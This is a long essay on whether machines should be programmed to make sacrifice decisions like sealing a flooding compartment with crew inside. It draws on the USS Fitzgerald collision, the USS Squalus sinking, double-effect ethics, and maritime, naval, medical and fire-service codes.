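# Whether machines should be programmed to make the life-and-death choices of ship's officers and other professionals

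## The dilemma and what it would mean to program it

A ship's officer fighting a flood or a fire may have to close off a compartment with crew members still inside. Closing it keeps the water or smoke from spreading and may save everyone else aboard, but it may also kill the people inside. This is a sacrifice dilemma, a choice in which protecting many people requires an act that will probably kill a few identified people. Other professions face their own versions. Doctors in a disaster, for example, practise triage, which means deciding whom to treat first, or at all, when there is not enough care for everyone.

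Engineers have already automated parts of damage control, the work of containing fire, flooding and smoke so that a ship survives. Whether they should also program a machine to shut a door with people still behind it depends partly on what that decision involves and how much of it the machine would make.

### The hatch on the USS Fitzgerald

In the early morning of 17 June 2017, the container ship ACX Crystal and the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided off Japan. The Crystal's bow opened a hole of about 13 by 17 feet in the destroyer's side. This left a sleeping compartment, Berthing 2, open to the sea, according to the U.S. Navy's *Supplemental Preliminary Inquiry and Line of Duty Determination* (2017). Thirty-five of the roughly 300 crew members were in the compartment. Survivors later estimated that water nearly filled it within 30 to 60 seconds. USNI News' *Timeline* (2017) puts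 the collision at 1:30 a.m. and the report of complete flooding at 1:31.

Seven sailors died, and most of the survivors left by a ladder and a scuttle, a small opening in a larger watertight hatch that sailors can open and shut separately. Two sailors stayed at the foot of the ladder to help the others until the water forced them up. Before they climbed, they looked through the water and saw nobody, but from the top they reached down and pulled out two more people, both completely submerged. Three sailors then shouted into the flooded space. Nobody answered, and they saw no shadows moving. Water was now shooting up through the scuttle too hard for them to shut it, so they left it partly open, climbed one deck and closed the hatch there.

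Some 290 people were at risk if the water kept spreading, and up to seven if the hatch closed. The sailors at the ladder had seconds to decide, and they did not know how many people were below or whether any were still alive. Nobody may ever find out, according to a Washington Post report that ran in The Day as *Navy sailors made tough call to seal flooding compartments*. Closing the hatch could drown a shipmate, which could not be undone, but waiting for better information was also a gamble because flooding in the next compartment would be hard to reverse.

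They also could not be sure that the ship's survival depended on sealing the room. Jerry Hendrix, a retired Navy captain, said in WGBH's *A Hero's Story From the Scramble to Survive on the USS Fitzgerald* (2017) that leaving it unsealed risked the entire ship. An unnamed member of the Navy told the Post that, in retrospect, the ship had had little chance of sinking. But the same person credited the crew's quick action with keeping the situation from getting worse, so it is unclear from the remark what would have happened if the hatch had stayed open.

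A programmer's obvious first step would be to count lives. Let *p* be the added chance that the ship sinks, with all *N* other people aboard, if the hatch stays open. Let *k* be the number of living people below and *q* the chance that each would get out through an open hatch. Closing the hatch then saves lives on average whenever *p* × *N* is greater than *q* × *k*. With 293 others, and seven people below who would all have escaped, the threshold for *p* is 7/293, about 2.4 per cent. If each of the seven had one chance in ten, it drops to about 0.24 per cent. These figures are illustrative (a sinking destroyer would not drown everybody), but by this count alone, even a "little chance" of sinking could justify closing the hatch. But a machine that used such a count to shut the scuttle once the water had reached the top of the compartment would have trapped the two sailors whom their shipmates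 then pulled out alive.

### Killing, letting die and double effect

Many people think that numbers like these are not enough, because killing someone is harder to justify than failing to save someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts two cases that the philosopher James Rachels used against that idea. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels argued that if Jones is no better than Smith, killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that even if an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die are equally bad, it takes much stronger reasons to justify overriding a person's right not to be killed than to justify overriding a claim to rescue.

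It is hard to say whether closing a hatch on a sailor kills him or lets him die. One test asks whether he would have died had the agent been absent. A sailor pinned by wreckage in the far corner would have drowned anyway, so by this test closing the hatch does not kill him. The last survivor of Berthing 2 was swimming towards the light from the scuttle, so by the same test anyone who had closed it on him would have killed him. The person at the hatch cannot tell which of these sailors is below. The test also has trouble with cases where someone else would have done the same thing. A torturer plainly kills his victim even if a colleague would have done so in his absence, and the same difficulty arises with two sailors at one hatch, either of whom would have closed it.

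Leaving the hatch open does not clear an officer of blame either. The encyclopedia's example of an appalling case of letting die is a parent who fails to feed a child. An officer who lets the ship fill with water is failing people in their charge, so the omission is closer to the parent's than to a stranger's failure to help.

The doctrine of double effect instead distinguishes intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. Joseph Mangan's version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, has four conditions. The act must be good in itself or at least indifferent; the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one; the bad effect must not be the means to the good one; and there must be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the harm. The usual illustration contrasts a bomber who aims at civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who aims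 at a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die.

Closing a hatch fits the permissive side quite well. The hatch would stop the water just as well if the compartment were empty, so nobody's death is the means of stopping it. Critics reply that shutting people into a flooding compartment is so close to drowning them that calling their deaths "foreseen but not intended" can look like a trick of wording. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In Joshua Knobe's experiments, people were also more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapproved of it, so someone who uses intention to decide whether closing the hatch was wrong may have already judged it wrong.

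Any intention behind a machine's choice presumably belongs to the people who designed it. Plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect also require agents to look for less harmful alternatives and keep the harm as small as they can, and engineers could build that requirement into a machine. Michael Walzer went further and held that agents must accept some extra risk themselves to reduce the harm, as the sailors on the Fitzgerald did while the water rose around them.

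### Who bears the risk

People give more help to one particular person in trouble than to a large, vague group with the same need. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, and it matters to the question of who should decide about a hatch, and when. At night the Fitzgerald sailed in a condition the Navy calls Modified ZEBRA. The crew kept the interior doors shut, along with the hatches at the main deck and below, but left open the scuttles, small openings in the hatches, so that people could move about. Keeping the hatches shut will sooner or later slow somebody's escape. The people who wrote the procedure didn't know whose, so to them the loss was statistical, a slightly higher risk for every sailor in the fleet. The sailors at the ladder were dealing with people who, as Hendrix put it, might have had the next bunk.

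On a strict count of lives, the difference is a bias, but the two situations also differ in substance. A small risk that everybody shares may leave each sailor better off, including the one who eventually dies of it. Once the water is in, the people below can no longer gain anything from sharing the risk.

Whether the people at risk accepted danger with their job also matters. Gary Rehm, a 37-year-old petty officer, pushed a shipmate clear of a falling locker and did not get out. "It's always dangerous in the military. You take your chances," his father told the reporter for WGBH. His mother remembered her son asking what could happen to him on a big ship. Both remarks probably reflect how people sign on, accepting danger in general without imagining being trapped behind a closed hatch. On a destroyer, this argument gives no reason to favour one side of the hatch over the other, because everyone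 on both sides is crew. It has more force on a ferry, where the people behind the door may be engineers and those above it passengers who accepted no such danger.

### What the trolley problem leaves out

Discussions of machines and sacrifice usually start with the trolley problem. In Philippa Foot's original, the driver of a runaway tram must either let it run over five people or steer it onto a track where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver, who would kill either one person or five, with a bystander at a switch, who could either kill one or let five die. Most people still thought it permissible to turn the tram. Thomson later changed her mind. She argued that because few of us would turn the tram onto ourselves, we are not entitled to turn it onto a stranger.

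People who build tests for machines still use the trolley problem. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for the moral behaviour of artificial agents, lists several variants among the dilemmas its method could cover. The trolley problem is a poor model of the decision to seal the hatch, because the bystander knows exactly how many people will die on each track, while nobody on the Fitzgerald knew how many were below, whether they were alive, or whether the ship would sink. Other researchers have begun to include some of this uncertainty. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes 750 dilemmas for language models, with complications such as an option that fails half the time, facts that only one party knows, and a choice that nobody can reverse. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) builds on the idea that a decision should be judged by the circumstances in which it was made. By that standard,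 the later opinion that the Fitzgerald would probably have floated is little reason to fault the sailors who sealed the hatch.

The bystander also has no professional role and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, owes no special duty to the five or to the one. The entry questions whether so bare a case can serve as a precedent for programming self-driving cars. An officer owes something to everyone aboard and cannot walk away from the decision. Students in the U.S. Naval Academy's ethics course *Military Means and Military Ends* discuss whether an officer can "choose not to choose". They also watch a clip from the submarine film *Crimson Tide* and consider what a commanding officer should say to the men who closed a hatch on orders. That second question doesn't arise in the tram case, because the person who decides also pulls the lever. Admiral James Stavridis, who once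 commanded a sister ship of the Fitzgerald, told the Post that the damage control assistant would give the command to close while in touch with the captain or the acting officer in charge. But the Fitzgerald's captain was stuck in his wrecked cabin, and in the Navy's account of those minutes at the ladder, the sailors act without any such command.

### Four degrees of handing over the choice

"Letting a machine decide" can mean several arrangements. Here they are for one flooding compartment.

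| The machine | At the compartment | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows the water level, the open doors and a forecast of the flooding | Works out what to do and orders it |
| Recommends (decision support) | Displays advice to close the hatch now | Orders the closure or refuses |
| Acts unless stopped (supervised automation) | Sounds a warning and starts to close the hatch | Watches, and can stop or reverse it |
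| Acts alone | Closes the hatch when its conditions hold | Finds out afterwards |

Delegation, meaning giving a machine authority to act, begins only at the level where the machine acts unless someone stops it. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, also uses four degrees, which Legal Wires describes as running from a crew with full operational control to a ship that operates entirely by itself. Those degrees apply to whole ships, while the levels in the table apply to a single decision, and a fully crewed ship can have a door that closes on its own.

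Machines that inform these decisions are already on sale. According to the manufacturer's description in Marine Link, the NAPA Emergency Computer uses flooding sensors and a 3D model of the ship to calculate how far the water will spread, how many compartments are at risk and whether the ship will stay upright. This amounts to an estimate of *p* in the sum above, but someone still has to supply the number of people below and their chances.

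When a machine only recommends, a person still gives the order, though perhaps less freely than it seems. A discussion of autonomy published by the National Academies includes the remark, "It is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong." An officer who keeps the hatch open against the machine's advice and loses the ship will have to explain that decision to an inquiry. A person can also be the adviser. In Radio Stockdale's *Dark Waters*, an interactive case used in the Naval Academy's leadership and ethics classes, the student plays someone who must recommend closing a hatch on trapped sailors.

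If a machine acts unless stopped, the officer can only veto its decision, which takes time and knowledge. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2024) examined meaningful human control, the requirement that a person keep real authority over an autonomous system, and concluded that technical and conceptual barriers rule it out in some maritime applications. Sealing a compartment that fills in under a minute may be one of them. The door also now closes if the officer does nothing, but that may not turn a killing into a letting die. Foot observed that an actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up. Similarly, an officer who watches the countdown run out has arguably closed the door.

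When the machine acts alone, people have to do all the moral weighing before the ship sails. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) says it is unclear how such systems would handle ethical dilemmas, and links the difficulty to people's disagreement about the answers.

### Advance rules and judgement on the spot

Modified ZEBRA is an advance rule, an instruction fixed before the emergency by people who do not know whom it will affect. The decision to reach into the water once more was a judgement by people who could see and hear what was happening. Both appear in an account by the news organisation ProPublica, quoted in Longreads' *The Navy Declines to Respond* (2019). Naval training required the two sailors at the ladder to seal the escape hatch. They hesitated and agreed to wait a few seconds more, and one of them called into the remaining air for anyone below to follow his voice.

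Stavridis described the rule the other way round. He told the Post that a crew would never seal a flooded area without knowing that all their shipmates had escaped, except in an extreme case that threatened the whole ship, when the damage control teams would decide in real time. In the other version, sailors seal the area unless they see reason to wait. A navy can accept both versions because the people at the hatch make the decision at the time. A programmer would have to pick one, and then define danger to the ship as an instrument reading.

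In that respect, any programmed closure starts out as an advance rule, however courts might later treat it under the defence of necessity. In *The Culture of Command*, a Naval War College paper, Pyle (2019) imagined a captain on trial over a collision that an autonomous system had caused. She argued for keeping captains responsible partly because technology responds consistently as programmed, and even a learning system stays within limits that people have set. That seems right for a float switch that shuts a door at a given water level. It is less clearly right for a system that combines a flooding forecast with an estimate of who is still alive, because its designers would have fixed the weights without foreseeing the resulting decision.

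Designers could also program the sailors' few seconds of waiting, but they would have to decide beforehand what should end the wait. On the Fitzgerald, the sailors stopped waiting when nobody answered and water was coming up through the scuttle. A machine would have had to detect both when the forward part of the ship had just lost power.

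## What seafarers', naval and medical codes say about sacrificing some to save others

A programmer who wanted a rule for the hatch could start with existing rules. Shipping regulators, navies, doctors and fire services have all written down what their members should do when they may not be able to save everybody. Most of these codes set out who decides and the order in which to do things. Only a few also set out whose life comes first, and the clearest of those are medical.

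### The master's protected judgement

A merchant ship's commander is called its master. The main international rule on the master's freedom to decide is regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the regulation in 2004 in *Resolution MSC.153(78)*. Under it, no owner, charterer, operating company or "any other person" may stand in the way of a decision that the master, using professional judgement, considers necessary to keep people safe at sea and protect the marine environment.

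An earlier version of the rule on the master's discretion protected only decisions necessary for safe navigation. Britain put it into law through the Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions' *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (1997). That wording plainly covers slowing down in a storm, but it is less clear that it covers shutting a door on a flooding engine room, which the present wording does.

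Regulation V/34-1 protects the master's decision but gives no guidance on what to decide. Suppose one master shuts a door on two engineers to protect 300 passengers, and another holds the door open for one more minute. Both can rely on the regulation if they judged their decision necessary. It bars the company from interfering, but it does not settle whether a court would later excuse the master.

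The words "any other person" could matter to whoever programs a ship. A company that installed an automatic door that the master could neither stop nor reopen would arguably be restricting a decision that belongs to the master. A door with an override would be easier to defend, at least on a ship with a master aboard. Autonomous ships also keep a human master under IMO's 2026 code.

IMO also regulates how companies run their ships, through its *International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, compulsory since 1998. Paragraph 5.2 requires each company to state in its procedures that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" about safety and pollution. Section 8 requires the company to identify possible emergencies, write procedures for them and hold drills. So people ashore write the rules in advance, and the master may override them. IMO kept the code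 general because no two companies are the same, and it left each company to decide whether to write a procedure for sealing a compartment with somebody inside.

One company's *Job Description Master* (2025) allows masters to take "whatever decision they consider necessary" for the safety of life at sea. It also makes them the owner's direct representatives, who must protect the owner's interests. These duties are hard to separate in a fire, because closing off a burning engine room may save both the passengers and an expensive ship. A master can be cross-examined about which they put first. If the company had programmed a machine to close the room, the questions would have to go to whoever set the priorities ashore, perhaps years earlier.

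### Command in a navy

The master's protection does not cover warships, because SOLAS chapter V excludes them unless it expressly provides otherwise, according to the UK government's *SOLAS V on Safety of Navigation*. Navies rely on their own rules of command.

Two of those rules have similar names. In international law, command responsibility makes superiors answerable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented or punished. The US Navy has a broader tradition of holding captains responsible for their subordinates' decisions, which Pyle calls the responsibility of command. The Fitzgerald's captain had gone to his cabin for the night, and the officer in charge on the bridge broke Navy procedures by not calling him. The Navy still removed the captain from command and court-martialled him. It later dropped the charges, for reasons that Pyle says were unrelated to their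 substance.

Captains therefore know before an emergency who will be held responsible for it. That may make them more careful, but it doesn't help them decide whether to close the hatch.

It is also uncertain how far the tradition applies to machines. Pyle quotes the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who argued that command responsibility governs relationships between human beings and that a machine has no place in a chain of authority and obedience. She replied that commanders can still answer for how they control a machine, and that this would discourage them from using one whose results are uncertain. But she also described a commander's duty as stewardship, which means setting rules, training and monitoring people, and punishing misconduct, and she conceded that it is unclear how commanders would do this with machines. A captain can watch an automatic hatch and switch it off, but punishing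 it would achieve nothing. If Pyle is right, much of the captain's responsibility would lie in deciding to sail with the system switched on.

### What damage control doctrine puts first

The US Navy took much of its damage control from Germany. After the First World War, it translated the German regulations and issued them to its largest ships (Schaub, 2014, *U.S. Navy Shipboard Damage Control*). The German text put controlling damage in battle above all other requirements. The same sentence called for "the faculty of decision and prompt, reliable action", so following even this firm priority required judgement.

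*Case Studies in Damage Control* (Middaugh and Pitrof, 2025), a volume by US Navy historians, gives the modern aim of damage control as keeping a ship afloat and ready to fight. Keeping the ship afloat can also protect the crew, who depend on it. But keeping it ready to fight can give a naval captain a reason to risk lives that a ferry's master would not have.

The U.S. Navy training manual *Damage Controlman* lists the tasks of damage control by number. Preserving stability and watertight integrity is first. Preventing casualties and giving first aid is fifth, after keeping vital systems running, fighting fires and dealing with chemical, biological or radiological contamination. The numbers may not be meant to rank the tasks by priority. If a programmer treated them as a ranking, the machine would always put keeping a compartment dry ahead of saving a sailor's life, which the Navy almost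 certainly did not intend.

A Navy lesson called *Principles of Controlling Flooding* does give an order of action, which it calls a "cookbook" procedure:

1. Isolate the flooding by setting boundaries around it.
2. Work out its effects and decide which spaces to pump out first.
3. Check whether the ship's stability is critical, meaning that it is in immediate danger of sinking or capsizing.

The third step has definite signs. One is a small or negative metacentric height, a measure of how strongly a ship rights itself when it heels. The crew would notice the ship rolling slowly and erratically and tending to hang at the end of each roll. Another is flooding that approaches or exceeds the limit in the ship's damage control book. A programmer could turn both signs into instrument readings, and together they would partly define the extreme case in which, according to Admiral Stavridis, a crew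 might seal an area without knowing that everyone was out.

But under this procedure, the crew sets the boundaries first and then works out the danger to the ship. That is sensible, since water keeps spreading while officers calculate. It is also hard to reconcile with Stavridis's extreme case, which depends on knowing the danger first. A machine that followed the lesson's sequence would close the door before estimating the danger of keeping it open.

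Several people can give the orders. According to U.S. Navy training material, everyone from the commanding officer to the most junior sailor is responsible for damage control, and the damage control assistant, who works under the engineer officer, coordinates the repair parties. Crews may also deliberately flood a compartment to level a leaning ship. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, the crew of the battleship West Virginia did this well enough that the ship settled upright on the mud, and it returned to action in 1944, Middaugh and Pitrof note. By 1930, some ships had remote controls for such flooding, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Damage Control*. The person who opened the valve could therefore be far from the compartment. An officer in a special control room looked after the ship's stability, and the damage control officer supervised by telephone from the central station.

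### When somebody is still inside

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Machinery Space Firefighting Doctrine for Class Bravo Fires* (2009) covers burning fuel and oil in engine rooms and similar spaces. It is an example of how detailed such a code can be, though the Coast Guard noted in 2022 that it might no longer be current. The engineer of the watch judges the fire and orders the crew either to fight it or to get out. The engineer stays in charge until the space is empty and the repair parties are ready, and then the damage control assistant takes over the firefighting. Crew members shut the doors, hatches and scuttles "when all personnel are out of the space". Everyone is counted at a muster point. The crew must evacuate the space before releasing any gas that could harm people inside.

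The doctrine appears to have no instruction for what to do when a headcount shows one person missing. It provides for people being left behind, since it lists rescuing trapped personnel among the main tasks of the team that goes back in. But after a gas release that team normally waits at least 15 minutes, and the doctrine warns that the only sure protection from carbon dioxide is to leave at once. It does deal directly with a lesser danger, forbidding firefighters to spray water fog into a burning space from outside while people are in it, because the steam could hurt them.

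Taken literally, the instructions on doors and gas require waiting until everyone is out, however badly the ship may need the door shut. But the Coast Guard also wrote that the doctrine "does not replace use of good judgment by all hands" and that unforeseen circumstances may call for something different. An officer can therefore depart from the literal rule, but has no stated rule for when to do so.

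Public rules that deal openly with closing a compartment on people known to be inside are hard to find, but that is only weak evidence that none exist. The US Navy's technical manuals, which are much longer than the Coast Guard doctrine based on them, may contain such a rule, as may a ship's own standing orders. In ProPublica's account of the Fitzgerald, training required the sailors at the ladder to seal the hatch, which suggests that navies at least teach something of the kind.

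### Doctors and firefighters

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, comes closer to an answer. In its Statement on Medical Ethics in the Event of Disasters, first adopted in 1994, it asks doctors to set priorities that will save the most lives. A doctor may pass over patients whose injuries are too severe for the care available in order to treat others, and the association does not count this as failing to help a person in mortal danger. It wants experienced doctors to do the sorting and to reassess patients regularly because their condition changes.

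Military doctors sort casualties in much the same way, commonly into four groups: people who need treatment immediately, people who can wait, people with minor injuries, and people the doctors do not expect to save with the resources they have. But armed forces also want their members back at work. Under what ethicists call reverse triage, doctors first treat the people who can soon return to duty, even if others need care more urgently. The usual example is a story from North Africa in 1943, in which American doctors gave scarce penicillin to soldiers with venereal disease ahead of soldiers with infected wounds, because those with venereal disease would be fit to fight sooner. Hospitals also use the term "reverse triage" for sending their healthiest patients home to free beds.

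Reverse triage, which gives priority to patients who can soon return to duty, conflicts with the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The First Convention, for war on land, and the Second, for war at sea, allow only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. The best defence of reverse triage is that the other patients may depend on the people who go back to work. This is quite persuasive on a burning ship, where a sailor who can return to a hose with a bandaged hand may save everybody in the sick bay, but less so if the sailor is going back to operate a gun.

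The two approaches would also need different information from a machine. To save the most lives, it would have to estimate each patient's chance of survival with and without treatment. For reverse triage it would need to know how soon each patient could work again, and how much that work was worth to everyone else. The second estimate depends on the battle or the fire as much as on the patient. (The American defence research agency DARPA has tried matching triage algorithms to people whom others trust with such decisions.)

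Neither approach fits the case of the hatch very well. A patient whom the doctor passes over dies of an existing injury, and nothing in the World Medical Association's principle lets a doctor kill one patient to save five others. Someone who closes a hatch on a swimmer about to reach it may be doing something much closer to killing. A programmer who borrowed "save the greatest number" from medicine would be using a rule about withholding treatment to justify shutting people in.

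NFPA 1500, a fire service safety standard from the US National Fire Protection Association, allows significant risk to firefighters only where they might save endangered lives. It accepts no risk to them where there is no possibility of saving lives or property. SOLAS is milder. According to Skuld's *SOLAS amendments for recovery of persons from the water*, it requires ships to carry plans for recovering people from the water, which must cover minimising the risk to the crew involved.

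The fire-service rule would probably have allowed the Fitzgerald's sailors to reach into the water one last time, because a rescue was still possible. The rule is harder to apply later, when the chance of rescue is very small but not zero. Someone at the hatch then has to decide when that chance is too small to count, and the standard doesn't set a percentage.

### What could go into a program

The claim that professional codes establish who decides and how, but not what to decide, fits SOLAS and the ISM Code well but is too strong for the others. The World Medical Association tells doctors what to aim for, fire services forbid pointless risks, and the Coast Guard's instructions, taken literally, forbid releasing carbon dioxide into a space with people inside. A programmer could use all of these as limits on what a machine may do.

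The U.S. Coast Guard doctrine contains the most material that could be programmed directly, but each of its measurable conditions comes with something a person still has to judge.

| Decision | What a machine could check | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Fight the fire or leave | Whether it covers more than 10 square feet, when portable extinguishers may fail; whether fuel is spraying, which always counts as out of control | Whether the crew can cut off the fuel quickly and still escape |
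| Shut the doors and hatches | Whether the number at the muster point matches the number on duty | Whether a missing person is inside and alive |
| Release gas | Whether the crew has reported the space empty | Whether any danger to the ship justifies acting before then |
| Send a team back in | Whether 15 minutes have passed since the release | Whether to go sooner, on the commanding officer's direction |

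A machine that strictly followed the doctrine would leave the doors open and hold back the gas until the count was complete. It would not shut anyone in if the count was right, but it might lose the ship while waiting for a sailor who was already dead, or who was on deck and had missed the muster. To avoid that, the programmer would have to add an exception and decide how much danger to the ship outweighs one missing person. SOLAS, the ISM Code and the Coast Guard doctrine do not give that threshold, so the programmer or the company would have to set it.

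Under the ISM Code, the company writes a procedure and the master may depart from it. In software, this would be supervised automation. The arrangement seems reasonable for a fire that takes half an hour to spread, but less so for a compartment that floods as quickly as the one on the Fitzgerald.

### Whether sailors have consented

A navy might answer that its sailors volunteered, knew the dangers and swore to obey orders. It could add that they would have agreed to a strict rule about hatches before they sailed, when they all shared the risk. This is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker argument that the sailors consented to it, because it relies on an agreement they didn't actually make.

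What sailors accepted depends partly on what they had been told. A Coast Guard sailor who had read the fire doctrine would expect the crew to shut the doors after everyone was out. The Fitzgerald's sailors, who had trained on the escape hatch, had a better idea of what might happen to them. But people can usually withdraw their consent, as a patient can until the anaesthetic takes effect, and a sailor in a flooding compartment can't. Conscripts did not volunteer at all.

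The Navy treats some sacrifices as more than a sailor owes. In May 1942 a Japanese bomb hit the aircraft carrier Yorktown in the Battle of the Coral Sea. Middaugh and Pitrof recount that Lieutenant Milton Ricketts, dying of his wounds, opened a valve, pulled out part of a fire hose and aimed the water at the flames before he fell dead beside it. He received the Medal of Honor, which the United States gives for conduct beyond the call of duty. If joining the Navy meant agreeing to die for the ship, there would have been less reason to single him out. This doesn't prove that a captain may never order someone into almost certain death, because Ricketts acted without waiting for an order, and that may be part of what the medal recognised. But his case differs from that of a person behind a closed hatch, who doesn't choose to be sacrificed.

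Military authority may therefore do more to justify such orders than consent does. Pyle cites the military lawyer Michael Smidt, who noted that commanders have powers over their subordinates, and accompanying duties, that civilian superiors normally lack. Merchant seafarers have signed an employment contract and passengers have bought a ticket, but neither looks much like permission to be shut in. The captain whose authority sailors accept is also aboard with them and will have to answer for the order. A navy that gave the decision to a machine would be changing the terms on which sailors accept that authority, and it ought at least to tell the crew before they sailed.

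## Closing a watertight door: USS Squalus and the rules for powered doors

On the morning of 23 May 1939, an electrician's mate named Lloyd Maness shut a watertight door inside a sinking American submarine, USS Squalus. The 33 people on his side survived, and the 26 on the other side died. Within days he explained that his training had left him no room to consider what would happen to them. Passenger ships now have powered doors that an officer can close from the bridge. The rules for those doors let anyone at a door open it again, including people left behind.

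### The dive

The Squalus was a new boat, practising off the New Hampshire coast for its official trials. It had made three good dives the day before the accident. Lieutenant W. T. Doyle, in *Statement of USS Squalus Survivor, I*, recalled that the crew prepared to dive from 8 a.m. until about 8:25. Two officers checked the compartments and told him in person that they were ready. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Squalus (SS-192)* gives the time of the accident as 7:40, probably in standard time, since Doyle used daylight saving time.

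Harold Preble, a civilian naval architect who stood in the control room with a stopwatch in each hand, gave the most exact timings in *Statement of USS Squalus Survivor, II* (1939). All four engines had stopped within seven seconds of the first diving alarm. At nine seconds, a light on the indicator board showed that the main induction valve, which supplied air to the engines, was shut. The crew then let compressed air into the boat until the barometer registered it, a routine check that the hull was airtight. Doyle reported to the captain, Lieutenant Oliver Naquin, "pressure in the boat, green board".

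The boat passed 35 feet after 38 or 39 seconds and 50 feet after 58 seconds, and Naquin complimented Doyle on the dive. As it levelled off, somebody telephoned the control room to report that the engine room was flooding. The crew blew the ballast tanks, forcing the water out with compressed air to make the boat rise. The boat seemed to stop sinking at about 80 feet. Then the stern dropped, and the submarine slid to the bottom in 240 feet of water. Preble estimated the steepest angle at roughly 45 degrees.

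Doyle had watched the indicator board closely, ready to blow the tanks if the boat went too deep. He saw no change until the lights failed, by which time the sea was already inside. A few hours later, a surviving officer told a rescue ship by emergency telephone that the "high induction" was open, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Report of Rescue Operations*. After the Navy raised the submarine in September, the board of inquiry went aboard and watched a test in which one valve failed to close. The Waikato Times' *Sunken Submarine* (1939) noted that this resembled what Naquin believed had happened.

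### Who came through the door

Preble was trying to release more compressed air when water burst from a ventilation pipe above him and knocked him forward. From there he saw others close the door to the after battery room, the next compartment towards the stern. Water was already flowing through the doorway. Another man was struggling to shut a ventilation valve above the door, and water kept coming through that too. *Salvage of USS Squalus*, on ibiblio, estimates that about 50 tons of water had entered the control room by the time the door was closed.

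Accounts differ on how many men got through before the door closed. Maness's own version appears in Papers Past's *Chamber Filled With Water*, a news agency report from that week that misspells his name. He had partly closed the door when he heard the cries of five shipmates, and he held it open for a moment while they came through. The writer Carl LaVO, quoted in *Routine test dive turned into tragedy* (Lillard, 1989), also gave the number as five and described them staggering uphill, half-swimming. The New England Historical Society's *The Greatest Submarine Rescue Ever* gives the number as eight.

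Five is the better-supported number because it comes from Maness himself, although later writers may simply have repeated it. The two survivors' statements, by Preble and Doyle, give no figure.

It is also unclear who decided to close the door. In the New England Historical Society's version, Naquin ordered Maness to do it. Smith's *USS Squalus (SS-192)* describes a junior sailor who acted on his own initiative and whose assigned job was to stand by that door and close it in an emergency. Both could be true, since a captain might well shout an order to a man who already knew what to do. If Smith is right about the assignment, the Navy had decided before the boat left port that the door should be closed in an emergency, and the captain's order would have added little.

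The survivors could not find out whether anyone was alive on the other side. In Papers Past's *Grim Drama*, Judson Bland, another electrician's mate, described trying for hours to reach the after compartments. Doyle never heard a sound from them. In *We Rescue The Men From The U. S. S. Squalus*, Shilling, a naval doctor on the rescue ship, recalled that Naquin thought the chances of the men aft were very remote unless they had shut themselves into the after torpedo room. Experts expected that room to be the driest because it was farthest from the open valve. Two days after the sinking, rescuers opened its hatch and found water up to the opening.

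Maness could not have waited for that information. Like the crew of the Fitzgerald, he had to act without knowing how many people were still alive behind the door, but the case for closing it was clearer on the Squalus. The Fitzgerald might have floated with its hatch open, whereas the Squalus was going to the bottom, and everyone forward depended on the compartments that were still dry.

### Whether Maness was following a rule

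Maness said in the agency report that he realised men must be trapped aft, but that "at such times as this there is no time for sentiment". He said, "We are trained rigidly to act", and that he had given his shipmates' fate no more consideration than he would have expected from them in his place.

By his own account, he was carrying out a rule set in advance. The people who wrote the drill had already weighed the choice, and he had only to recognise the emergency and pull the door shut. In his last remark he also defends the rule on the ground that sailors would have agreed to it before they sailed. That defence carries more weight from a man who lived under the rule than from an official ashore, though he was among those the closed door had saved.

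Maness's actions were less rigid than his words. Smith thinks Maness probably should have shut the door as soon as the flooding began, and that nobody would have blamed him for doing so. Instead, he held it open because he could hear people coming. The rule seems to have required him to close the door but let him decide exactly when.

If five men came through before Maness closed the door, a machine that shut it at the first sign of water would have killed them and left 28 alive. Let *r* be the chance that waiting would kill all 33. Waiting saves more lives on average if 33 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 28, which means that *r* must be below 5/33, or about 15 per cent. If eight men came through, the limit rises to about 24 per cent. These figures hold only if everyone forward would otherwise have survived, and Maness had no way to estimate *r*. But they suggest that a short wait for people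 within reach can be worth a considerable risk.

A machine could be given the same exception, perhaps using microphones or cameras to detect anyone approaching and holding the door until they passed. The difficulty would come if people kept arriving. Maness had to decide that he could wait no longer, while water poured through the opening and the boat's tilt made the door harder to close. A programmed limit, such as a depth of water at the door or a maximum number of seconds, could shut out someone who was about to get through.

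He also had a personal reason to wait. His best friend, Sherman Shirley, was in the after part of the boat, and Maness was to be best man at Shirley's wedding the following Sunday. A machine would not have had this information, which some people would count in its favour, since a door should not stay open longer for a friend than for a stranger. But as far as the accounts show, Maness didn't give his friend extra time. In the New England Historical Society's account, he thought of Shirley only after the door had clicked shut. He changed his timing because he heard people calling, and that helped men who had no special claim on him.

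His explanation is weak evidence of what he was thinking, because it is a few sentences in a news agency report, given after he knew the outcome. The Navy also monitored what survivors told the press. When McLemore (1939) interviewed Bland, senior officers sat nearby to stop him if he began to discuss anything controversial. Bland praised the "super-strength" of the sailor who slammed the door, but nobody asked him whether closing it had doomed the men behind it. Smith writes that Maness never spoke publicly about the sinking, which conflicts with the agency report. Maness died in 1944, when another submarine, USS Growler, sank with everyone aboard.

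### Preventing the choice

Naquin told the inquiry in June 1939 that a simple automatic device might have saved the boat. It would have kept the ballast tanks from flooding, and so the submarine from diving, until the main induction valves had closed. Such an interlock had been recommended 19 years earlier, after the submarine S-5 sank, according to the Evening Post's *Squalus Disaster* (1939). Naquin was technically the defendant and had reason to point to missing equipment, but the valve test in September supported his account of the cause.

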